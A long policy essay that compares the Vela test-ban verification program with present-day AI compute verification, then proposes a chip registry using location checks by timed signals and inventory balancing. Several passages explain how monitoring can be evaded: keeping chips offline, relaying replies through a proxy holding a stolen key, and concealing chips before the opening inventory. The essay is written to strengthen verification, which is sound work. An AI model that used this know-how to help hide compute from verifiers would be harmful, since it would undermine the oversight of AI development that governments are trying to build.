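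The experts met in Geneva that July and August. They thought that explosions in the air or the sea would be fairly easy to detect. But an underground explosion can trap all its radioactive debris, leaving only seismic waves to detect, and earthquakes produce those too. As Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, an American explosion called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT.

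They also had only one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground should first move up at some stations and down at others. Identifying a small event this way takes many stations with clear records.

The size of the monitoring network depended on how small a test the states wanted to catch. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion. The conference settled on a British design with 160 to 170 land posts, which was supposed to identify 90 percent of events at five kilotons. Inspectors would have to investigate the remaining 20 to 100 events a year.

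That agreement lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, called Hardtack II, and its seismologists concluded that explosions of a given yield made weaker seismic waves than they had thought. Many more earthquakes would therefore resemble a small test. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviets that the Geneva network would reliably identify explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion.

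Detecting underground tests looked even harder after Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade it.

### The Berkner panel and its budget

The White House asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner how to repair the system. In its March 1959 report, the panel recommended putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10. It also judged that a cavity would probably make an explosion look only about ten times smaller. Its most important advice was to pay for basic research.

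Seismology was then a tiny field. According to the National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation*, it depended on a handful of dedicated workers, and most observatories lacked properly calibrated instruments at the end of the Second World War. Richards and Zavales report that US national support for pure seismology was about $0.7 million a year before 1960. The panel asked for $18 million a year, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions.

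Within six months, on September 2, 1959, the Defense Department started a program under its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961) puts the budget for the seismic work at $10 million in the first fiscal year. Eisenhower announced an expansion in May 1960, and spending rose to about $66 million a year. US consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since then, so these sums equal about $110 million and $730 million today.

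Either the higher rate didn't last or it included a lot besides seismology. The National Research Council puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, an average of about $20 million a year, which is close to what the panel had requested. The total would be about $2 billion in today's money.

### What the money bought

Vela had three branches: Vela Uniform for seismic detection, Vela Hotel for detection by satellite, and the smaller Vela Sierra for detecting explosions in the atmosphere and space from the ground.

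The best-known product of Vela Uniform was the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. Its designers chose proven instruments that needed little development. Each station had six seismometers, three for fast vibrations and three for slow ones. Stations marked every record with a calibration pulse at the beginning and end, so seismologists could compare the size of a wave at stations on different continents, which few earlier networks had allowed. The network eventually had 123 stations. By 1967, according to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, Vela had contributed about $9 million to it, less than a twentieth of what the program spent on seismology. American institutions had added more than $2.7 million and foreign ones perhaps $6.5 million.

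Technicians set up the first station in 1961 and had installed 52 by the following year, according to *Seismograph diplomacy*. Installation may have gone quickly partly because the United States presented the network to host countries as a contribution to basic seismology, without disclosing its full surveillance purpose. Such concealment would be a bad model for AI verification, because a government that discovers a hidden purpose in one monitoring device has good reason to refuse the next.

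In November 1961 the Defense Department awarded a $10 million research contract for a satellite that could detect nuclear explosions in space, as the Press newspaper reported in *Contract For Satellite* (1961). The first pair went into orbit about two years later, on October 17, 1963. Their designers planned for six months of service, but the early satellites worked for about five years.

Vela's researchers also needed explosions to study. They set off chemical ones from the start, but the Soviet Union protested that nuclear ones might help the United States develop weapons. This suspicion was reasonable, because the Defense Department planned to add studies of weapons effects to the seismic experiments. The two sides never agreed on safeguards, so the nuclear explosions had to wait until after the 1963 treaty, which left underground testing legal. Vela carried out seven by 1971. For the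 first, in October 1963, engineers exploded a 12-kiloton device in an earthquake-prone part of Nevada so that seismologists could compare the explosion with natural earthquakes nearby.

### How the threshold fell

The old test, based on the ground's first movement, turned out to be very unreliable. The ground always vibrates slightly, and a wave often grows out of this background without a clear first movement up or down.

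Seismologists found a better test by comparing body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which travel along its surface. An earthquake produces much larger surface waves than an explosion with body waves of the same size. In 1963 Brune and colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions whose shorter waves were equally strong. Most of the earthquakes had surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion.

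Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so each whole unit means waves ten times larger. An American test in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9. An earthquake with body waves of the same size would have had a surface-wave magnitude of about 6.1, meaning its surface waves would have been about 160 times larger.

Sykes and colleagues showed that 90 percent of events with a magnitude of 4.5 or more must be earthquakes because they happened more than 30 kilometers deep or more than 25 kilometers out to sea. Comparing the two kinds of wave was enough to classify the other 10 percent.

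| Date | Monitoring system | Smallest event it could reliably identify |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Geneva design, about 170 posts | 5 kilotons |
| January 1959 | Same design, after the Hardtack II data | About 20 kilotons |
| Late 1960s | Standardized network and new methods | Magnitude 4.5, or about 5 kilotons in Nevada and just over 1 at the main Soviet site |
| In hindsight | Geneva design with later methods | Magnitude 3, or well under 1 kiloton |

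The yields in the last two rows come from formulas that seismologists fitted years later. The late-1960s figure slightly overstates what the standardized network could detect, because the network would have needed more stations in Europe and Asia to detect every event of that size there. Even so, Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s the methods had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963. No one built the Geneva network, which they think would have improved on that level about tenfold.

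Romney's figures had been far too pessimistic. The estimate given to Congress implied that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

### Same data, opposite conclusions

Scientists from both sides met again in Geneva in November and December 1959 to discuss the Hardtack II data, and disagreed on nearly everything. The Soviets rejected the measurements because the Americans' seismographs didn't match the specification agreed in 1958. They also discarded readings that the Americans kept, from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers away, where the Earth's structure weakens the seismic waves.

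These choices led to different formulas for the magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a one-kiloton test, log Y is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. The Americans calculated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than such a test, and the Soviets calculated 3,000. Monitoring would have been hard if the American figures were right, but fairly easy if the Soviet ones were.

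Later research put the magnitude of a one-kiloton test at about 3.9 in Nevada, roughly halfway between the two estimates, and at about 4.45 at the main Soviet test site. Tests there were therefore easier to detect than even the Soviet delegation had argued. Neither side could have known this in 1959, because the Soviet Union didn't carry out its first underground nuclear test until October 1961.

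Barth found that every scientist's position at the meeting matched that scientist's nationality, but found no evidence that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments. The Americans had no instructions to disagree, and Hans Bethe, one of the physicists who presented the cavity theory, strongly supported a test ban. The data were thin enough that honest people could read them either way, and a scientist who distrusted the other country had reason to choose the more cautious reading.

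### Seven inspections or three

By 1960 diplomats were bargaining over what to do about events that seismologists couldn't identify. The United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the sites, but the Soviet Union feared that the inspectors would be spies.

The Americans first asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Vela's findings helped bring the number down. In 1962, better records showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not 100. Only 10 to 15 events of that size would remain unidentified. After the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections, while Khrushchev offered two or three. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Americans were asking for seven in early 1963 and the Soviets were offering three. Separate talks about sealed automatic stations on Soviet soil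 stalled at the same two numbers.

Suppose there were 12 unidentified events in a year, one of them was a secret test, and a visit to the right site always found the evidence. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have caught the test 58 percent of the time with seven inspections and 25 percent with three. But developing a weapon usually takes several tests. If three of the 12 events were tests, the chance of catching at least one would have been 95 percent with seven inspections and 62 percent with three.

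Seismologists could supply the 12 in this calculation, but they couldn't say whether a 62 percent chance was good enough. Daley likewise points out that each number in the real negotiations was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

Compromising on five inspections probably wouldn't have produced a treaty. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections should work, and Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban even if the two sides had agreed on a number. When negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963, the American delegation included a seismologist, Frank Press, who hoped to talk to Soviet colleagues. The Soviets said all of them were out of town or otherwise unavailable. Within ten days the negotiators agreed on a ban that covered the atmosphere, space and the sea, left out underground tests, and didn't mention verification.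 Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### Too late for 1963

Vela had less than four years before the Moscow talks, but its methods took eight to ten years to become good enough, so the lead time was about twice the time available. This suggests that Vela started too late, though that may not be the whole explanation.

An earlier start would have helped less than this suggests. To be ready by 1963, the program would have had to begin in the mid-1950s. Funding could have produced better seismographs then, but nobody had yet carried out a fully contained underground nuclear test for them to record. Richards and Zavales note that the greatest improvements came from monitoring the tests that continued after 1963.

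An earlier start might have improved the timing of the bad news, however. Research on verification often finds weaknesses first and remedies later. Hardtack II and the cavity theory both arrived in the middle of the negotiations, when opponents of a ban could use them and nobody had an answer ready. The answers came in the following years. For example, Vela's researchers planned a small explosion in a cavity, and by 1965 they had spent more than $3.2 million without starting to dig it. Evading a ban this way was evidently much harder than it had looked on paper. AI verification has produced similar bad news, such as Kimpson and colleagues' finding that a power meter alone could miss a very large amount of hidden computing. Finding this out now is much better than finding it out during a negotiation.

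The satellites may have influenced the 1963 treaty more than the seismology did. Tests in space were hard to detect, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made better monitoring one of four conditions for supporting the treaty. That condition was easier to meet because a monitoring program was already under way. Defense Media Network quotes Tony Tether, a former director of DARPA, as saying that the United States signed only because of the satellites. That is probably too strong, since none had flown when the treaty was signed and other methods could already detect most tests in the air.

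### The later treaties

In *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification*, Jih (2024), a seismologist at the US State Department, credits the Defense Department's research from Vela onward with providing the technical basis for all American test-ban negotiations. The record after 1963 supports only a weaker claim.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismographs all over the world could detect an explosion that large, but measuring its size was difficult. An American who applied the formula for Nevada tests to a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have estimated about 470 kilotons and suspected a serious violation. The rock under the main Soviet site transmits seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, and research eventually showed how to correct for the difference.

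Even after the correction, the United States didn't ratify the treaty until 1990. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a National Academies report, says this was partly because there were no measures to calibrate the monitoring systems until the late 1980s, when the two countries also measured each other's tests in a joint experiment. In *The politics of verification*, Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) studied the talks from 1982 to 1990, which produced new verification procedures and changed attitudes toward Soviet compliance. They also found that people had misused technical arguments to promote a political agenda, much as in 1959.

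The comprehensive treaty of 1996 owes more to the research. It is about 50 times as long as the 1963 treaty, mainly because of its verification provisions. These call for 170 seismic stations, almost exactly the number of posts in the 1958 plan, and for other sensors that detect the sound of explosions or sample the air. Without decades of work on small seismic signals, few governments could have trusted such a system. Yet the treaty still isn't in force, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States, haven't done so.

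Vela was therefore probably necessary for a complete ban, but far from sufficient. Research reduced the number of events the two sides had to argue about from hundreds a year to almost none. It could not make either side want a ban, and while the results were uncertain, they gave both sides arguments. A government that funds verification research should expect it to improve the chances of a treaty if the politics become favorable, but not to change the politics.

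### Returns without a treaty

Much of the money would have been well spent even if no government had signed a treaty. During the 1960s, the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located rose three- to fivefold. Maps of these earthquakes showed narrow belts along the edges of the Earth's plates. Seismologists also use wave patterns to work out which way a fault has slipped, and with the new network, inconsistent results fell from about 20 percent to less than 1 percent. These findings became some of the main evidence for plate tectonics. Researchers also discovered gamma-ray bursts, the most violent explosions known in the universe, by accident in data from the satellites.

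Benefits like these count on the left side of the test for starting early, whether or not governments come to want a limit. In the earlier example of a tool that was very likely useless, the expected benefit fell $400 million short of the cost, so another $500 million of benefits from other uses would be enough to pass the test.

The useful by-products didn't protect the budget. The seismograph network cost less than $1 million a year to run, but after 1967 Vela began to withdraw its support, and no other agency had the money to take over fully. The National Science Foundation helped rescue the network when it nearly failed. A decade later, three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a maintenance visit. ARPA's budget for seismic research and arrays fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, before adjusting for inflation. In the 1990s, while diplomats were negotiating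 the comprehensive treaty, one of the main university programs had such unstable funding that many leading seismologists stayed away.

Research agencies usually want to move on once the research is done, so whoever funds a tool for monitoring AI should decide early who will maintain it, particularly if a treaty may be 20 years away.

### What AI verification gets

The known funding for AI verification is closer to what American seismology received before Vela than to Vela's own budget. Seismology received $0.7 million a year before 1960, or about $8 million in today's money. Grants for research on FlexHEG, sealed hardware that would check a chip's work, came to $4.1 million in 2024. In 2025 the grant adviser Longview Philanthropy invited proposals for a further $2 million to $10 million. Even if Longview awarded the full $10 million, the 2024 and 2025 grants together would be about a fiftieth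 of one year of Vela's spending at its higher rate.

These figures leave out what companies spend on their own security features and pilots, and what governments spend on work such as the red team now attacking Lucid Computing's racks. AI verification may also need less money than Vela, which had to equip stations around the world and explode nuclear devices. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a whole FlexHEG development program would cost $10 million to $100 million, less than Vela's first year in today's money.

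AI verification already has something like the Berkner panel's list of research topics in the list of open problems by Baker and colleagues. They suggest DARPA, government AI institutes and philanthropists as possible funders, and say the US standards agency could run a contest to attack the designs. The Berkner panel's advice led to an agency being ordered within six months to carry it out, with funding that lasted a decade. As far as public reports show, the US government has not yet given anyone a comparable task for AI.

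A funder who copied Vela too closely would make mistakes, because verifying AI limits differs from verifying a test ban in two important ways. First, seismic waves cross borders, so the United States could study Soviet tests from stations thousands of kilometers away. A training run sends out no such signal, and a verifier will need access to the data center or its power supply, which makes research that one country does alone less useful. Second, a one-kiloton explosion shakes the ground as much today as it did in 1960, so Vela's researchers could spend a decade learning to detect smaller explosions. AI developers need less compute every year to reach the same capability, so the training runs that a verifier must detect will keep getting smaller.

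Another difference, according to Daley, is that better analysis of records from AI chips would catch more cheating but also reveal more of a developer's secrets. Seismologists had less of this problem because seismic waves reveal the size of a bomb but very little about its design. Daley also notes that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable. A country that expects a lasting advantage from AI may have no interest in being monitored, however good the tools are.

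AI researchers can observe what they need to study more easily than Vela's scientists could. Vela's scientists waited years for explosions to study, and their best opportunities came only because the treaty they were working toward had failed. Companies carry out large training runs all the time, legally and with no reason to disguise them. Researchers with permission could record the power use and network traffic of dozens of these runs now, at little cost. If a limit takes effect, undisguised examples of the largest runs will become rare, and a verifier will need to know what they looked like.

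## How to build a compute registry from existing reports

Verifiers need to know which buildings hold AI chips before they can fit probes to power cables or taps to networks. A compute registry would give them an official record of which chips exist, who holds them and where they are. The United States doesn't have one, although American companies design most of the world's AI chips. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explains in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the US export control agency has no reliable way to know where chips end up after they leave the country.

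A government could start a registry within months, much sooner than a new chip feature would be ready. It should not wait, because the information the registry needs is being lost.

### What the record has to hold

A registry should record each chip's identity, owner, site, transfer history and eventual retirement. The identity should come from the key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, since anyone can swap a serial-number label. The retirement entry needs proof of destruction, or an owner could report a working chip as scrapped and keep using it.

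The name on an invoice is not enough to identify the owner. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation over chip smuggling, is an example. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), its ownership passed to a new Singapore entity in November 2023, three weeks after Washington blocked sales of AI chips to all companies headquartered in China. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Its suppliers needed no license because on paper it was Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Only a record of transfers would have shown those later deliveries.

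The opening inventory, a list of every chip in existence on the day the registry starts, is the hardest part to reconstruct later. On December 3, 2026, senators repeatedly asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he did not give a number. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects investigators to have to work through Nvidia and all its customers to find out, even though the question covers only one company and about three years of sales.

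A chip may also go from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*), and each seller may know only the next buyer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies used to have employees follow a production run from the factory to its destination and account for every sealed crate. Nobody can do that for millions of chips. US rules require exporters to keep their records for only five years, so a company that exported an H100 in 2023 can discard the paperwork in 2028, when the chip will probably still work.

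### What governments already collect

Several laws already make companies report something about AI or data centers. None of them produces a list of chips.

| Duty | Who reports | What | To whom | What a registry would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations | That the model passes the threshold; serious incidents | European Commission | The chips and their location |
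| EU data-center energy reporting | Operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Location, floor area, energy and water use | A European database | Number and type of AI chips; military sites |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework; critical incidents within 15 days | The public; the state's emergency services office | All hardware |
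| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Registration; safety framework; incidents within 72 hours | The public; the state's financial regulator | All hardware |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties like California's, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | The public; state authorities | All hardware |
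| China's filing rules for algorithms and generative AI | Companies whose public services could sway opinion | Type of service and algorithm; security assessment | Cyberspace Administration of China | A running record of chips; systems never offered to the public |
| US export licenses | Exporters of controlled chips | Chip type, quantity, buyer and stated end user | Commerce Department | Domestic sales, unlicensed exports, later resales |

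The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York and California deadlines, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audits.

Most of these duties concern models, companies or incidents. A company could own 100,000 chips, rent them all out and never appear in a report under the three state laws, because it had trained nothing itself. The European threshold has the same gap, and it becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less compute. Ansari finds that the EU, the UK and the United States have all relied on developers' own reports of their compute, with no independent way to check them.

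Still, a verifier could use a model notification to find hardware. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,200 H100s for 90 days, so every notification implies that a cluster exists. The Commission would only have to also ask where the developer trained the model and whose chips it used.

Energy reports are a better base for a list of sites. The 500-kilowatt reporting threshold is far below the roughly 35 megawatts that a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would draw, even on Nvidia's efficient B300s. Any single European site that could carry out such a run should therefore already be in the database, unless it is military. Adding the number and model of AI chips to the reporting form would make the database a rough registry.

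Export licenses come closest to recording chips, and they now cover more of them. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that rules the Commerce Department issued on November 16, 2026 require a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The rules also cover rental, with a threshold of 12 million points of processing performance supplied to Chinese companies from an overseas data center, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). An H100 scores roughly 15,800 points, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

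Companies hold much of the remaining information. Nvidia now reportedly demands customer lists from neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that buy its chips to rent them out. According to Ansari, cloud companies' billing systems record the type of chip, the hours of use and often the power drawn. But each company sees only its own customers, and no billing system covers chips that a developer runs in its own building.

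### A federal reporting rule that lasted under 15 months

The United States once had the beginnings of a registry. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Developers had to disclose training runs above 10^26 operations, along with the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or held a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

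Biden's executive order defined a large cluster as one that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, with links between machines faster than 100 gigabits a second. At 10^15 operations a second each, about 100,000 H100s would reach that threshold. No publicly known cluster was that big when he signed it, but several companies built one within the next two years.

In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It hadn't finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed a second order requiring agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order. As far as public reports show, nothing has replaced the cluster reports.

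Ansari treats the episode as proof that governments can administer compute reporting and that cloud companies can carry it out. The 90-day start supports the claim about governments. The claim about cloud companies goes too far, because the department never finished its separate rule on their foreign customers either.

The reports were easy to end because only one president's order required them and they served only a policy that the next president opposed. An act of Congress would have been harder to undo. Reports that another office used for its daily work, such as planning the electricity grid or catching smugglers, would also have been harder to end, but a registry meant only for a future treaty has no such users.

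### Measuring distance with a clock

Catching smugglers is what currently drives chip tracking in Washington, and the favored method is a timed signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. For a round trip of t milliseconds, the chip can therefore be no farther away than

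300 × t ÷ 2 kilometers

A reply in 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Several servers in different places narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

For example, a server in Singapore could check a chip that its owner says is in Malaysia, just across the strait. If the chip were really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, its reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. A reply in 2 milliseconds would rule Shenzhen out. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can make it look nearer only by having a device near the server answer in its place. That device would need the chip's signing key, which a state might be able to extract.

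The bound is loose in practice because light moves about a third slower in optical fiber than in a vacuum, cables don't run straight, and routers add delays. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory tracking, puts the accuracy at around 50 miles. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That requires the server to estimate the delay to within about a fifth of a millisecond. The method is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore, and it can't distinguish two data centers across the road from each other.

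The simplest way for a smuggler to evade a location check is to keep the chip offline. A missing reply is informative only if the verifier knows the chip exists and expects it to respond. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends combining timed signals with a central registry. It finds the software feasible and fairly cheap.

### What CSET found in October 2026

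CSET's researchers compared five ways to locate a chip: physical inspections, chips mailed in for inspection, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and timed signals. They judged each by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed signals met all four standards. The others were not secure enough, and some failed in other ways too.

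They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them. All the scenarios depend on the same model of how smugglers behave, so their large number is weaker evidence than it seems. CSET expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. It recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious replies.

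The ranking might well reverse for a treaty. An export agency is looking for smugglers and wants the most leads for its money. A treaty verifier is dealing with a state that may have the laboratories to steal keys, and an inspector who can open a rack and read a chip's identity on the spot is much harder to fool.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, so a registry needs customer records as well as addresses. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The example is sound, but the article goes too far in concluding that tracking is not feasible at scale, since Nvidia already monitors over 100,000 GPUs.

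### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would put location checks into law. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 to cover the high-performance chips that already need export licenses. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be a timed signal or a periodic audit at the buyer's site.

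| Step in the committee's version | Time allowed | Deadline if the bill becomes law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a security mechanism on covered exports | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce requires reports when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has not been diverted | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
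| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | 2 more years | December 2030 |

The 2025 version allowed only 180 days for each duty that is now due after one year. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that a "periodic" audit doesn't have to be a surprise, so an owner could move chips in or out before the auditors arrived. The objection is right, and a surprise count would cost little more.

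Section 6(c) may be the most important clause for a future registry. It would let Commerce keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this record to be mandatory, partly because it could help verify a treaty. Even a mandatory record would omit every chip sold within the United States, where the largest owners are based. Chips already abroad would come under the rule only when they changed hands.

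The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, so the account rests on Foster's word.

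Nvidia publicly objected to back doors and kill switches. The bill's text bars any reading that would require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, so it cannot be used to mandate an off-switch or a chip that stops working outside a set area. That protection may not last, because Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs.

On November 30, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free tool for verifying where chips are, but gave no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all of them were B300s, they would make up only about 0.5 percent of the 50 million H100-equivalents that may have been sold by the end of 2026. The tool also relies on signed reports that, according to Voltgrid News, work only on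 the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin, which excludes the H100.

By early December the act was close to passing. Congressional leaders had agreed to add it and two other export measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed news that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee supported the measures, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval needed. On December 5 the Council on Foreign Relations still described passage only as likely, and the final text could change the deadlines. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had denounced the measures in July.

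### Balancing the books

Once an owner is in the registry, a verifier can check the entries with simple bookkeeping:

opening stock + arrivals − departures − retirements − physical count = unaccounted

Here is a year at an invented operator:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock on January 1 | 40,000 |
| Plus arrivals | 12,500 |
| Minus chips sold or moved elsewhere | 3,000 |
| Minus chips destroyed | 1,500 |
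| Expected on December 31 | 48,000 |
| Minus physical count | 47,760 |
| Unaccounted | 240 |

Nuclear inspectors do the same sum for uranium and plutonium, but they have to allow for weighing errors and material stuck in pipes. Chips can be counted exactly and identified individually, so an honest operator can account for every one. The registry would also show which 240 chips are missing. If 200 of them are at the manufacturer for repair and the paperwork is late, that leaves 40 to explain. A secret run of 10^26 operations would need 240 missing chips from each of more than 130 operators of this size, so a single small gap matters much less than a pattern of gaps.

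The sum can't detect chips that were left out of the opening stock. If the operator had hidden 5,000 chips in another building before the registry began and declared 35,000, the expected total would fall to 43,000 and the count to 42,760. The difference would still be 240. To find the hidden 5,000, the verifier would need the manufacturer's sales records, which are easiest to get while the sales are recent.

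Reported transfers can also be checked against each other, because every arrival should match a departure recorded by someone else. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $30,000 each, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 107,000 H100s, or fewer after paying for the rest of each server. Customs records can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third country, so the gap is worth investigating but doesn't prove smuggling.

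### Smuggled chips and the world's stock

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each was about as fast as an H100, they would make up roughly 2 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. They would also be enough for 14 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations, although they are probably scattered among many owners. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced likely smuggling routes through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia and a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

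The 450,000 figure is a guess based on the more than ten smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed, and on researchers' estimates of how many others went unnoticed. For example, if the exposed schemes had moved 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 assuming half of all smuggled chips go undetected, and 500,000 assuming nine-tenths do. A registry would replace some of this guesswork with a count of sold chips that nobody can now account for.

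### Choosing what to count

A government that wants a registry soon should list sites first, then add the identity of each chip at the large ones. Sites are far fewer than chips and don't move, and officials can check a declared address against electricity records and satellite pictures. The government needs the chip identities too because a list of sites won't show that someone has removed half the chips from a building, and officials can't use it to calculate a chip balance.

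A registry of every chip would cover universities, small companies and perhaps hobbyists, for little benefit. With a threshold of 1,000 chips per site, a cheater who wanted 32,000 unregistered chips would need at least 33 sites and would have to train across them. Training across sites is possible and getting easier, but it is slower than using one building and involves more people who might reveal it. The rule should count chips under common control together, or an owner could put 999 in each of several neighboring buildings.

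A registry of only a few companies could cover most computing capacity because ownership is concentrated. If the five big American cloud companies still have the 71 percent share that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025, their reports alone would cover about 35 million of some 50 million H100-equivalents. These companies already keep detailed inventories for their own purposes. The estimate is incomplete because Epoch's data don't capture all owners. It also depends on converting every chip by its speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a registry should store the model and number of chips and leave the conversion for later.

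These five reports would still miss the chips a verifier worries about most, which are smuggled chips and those in secret government clusters. These are in the other 29 percent, and finding them gets harder as the list grows. The five companies also rent out much of what they own, so their reports would show where the chips are but not who is training on them, unless the reports also listed large customers.

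A public registry would let journalists and foreign governments look for mistakes, but it would also give thieves and saboteurs a list of targets. The EU's energy database is a workable compromise, because it keeps individual operators' reports confidential and publishes totals. A government could also publish a hash of the full registry every three months, which would reveal none of its contents. If the government later opened the registry to a rival, the rival could confirm that nobody had rewritten old entries once negotiations began, but not that the entries had been true.

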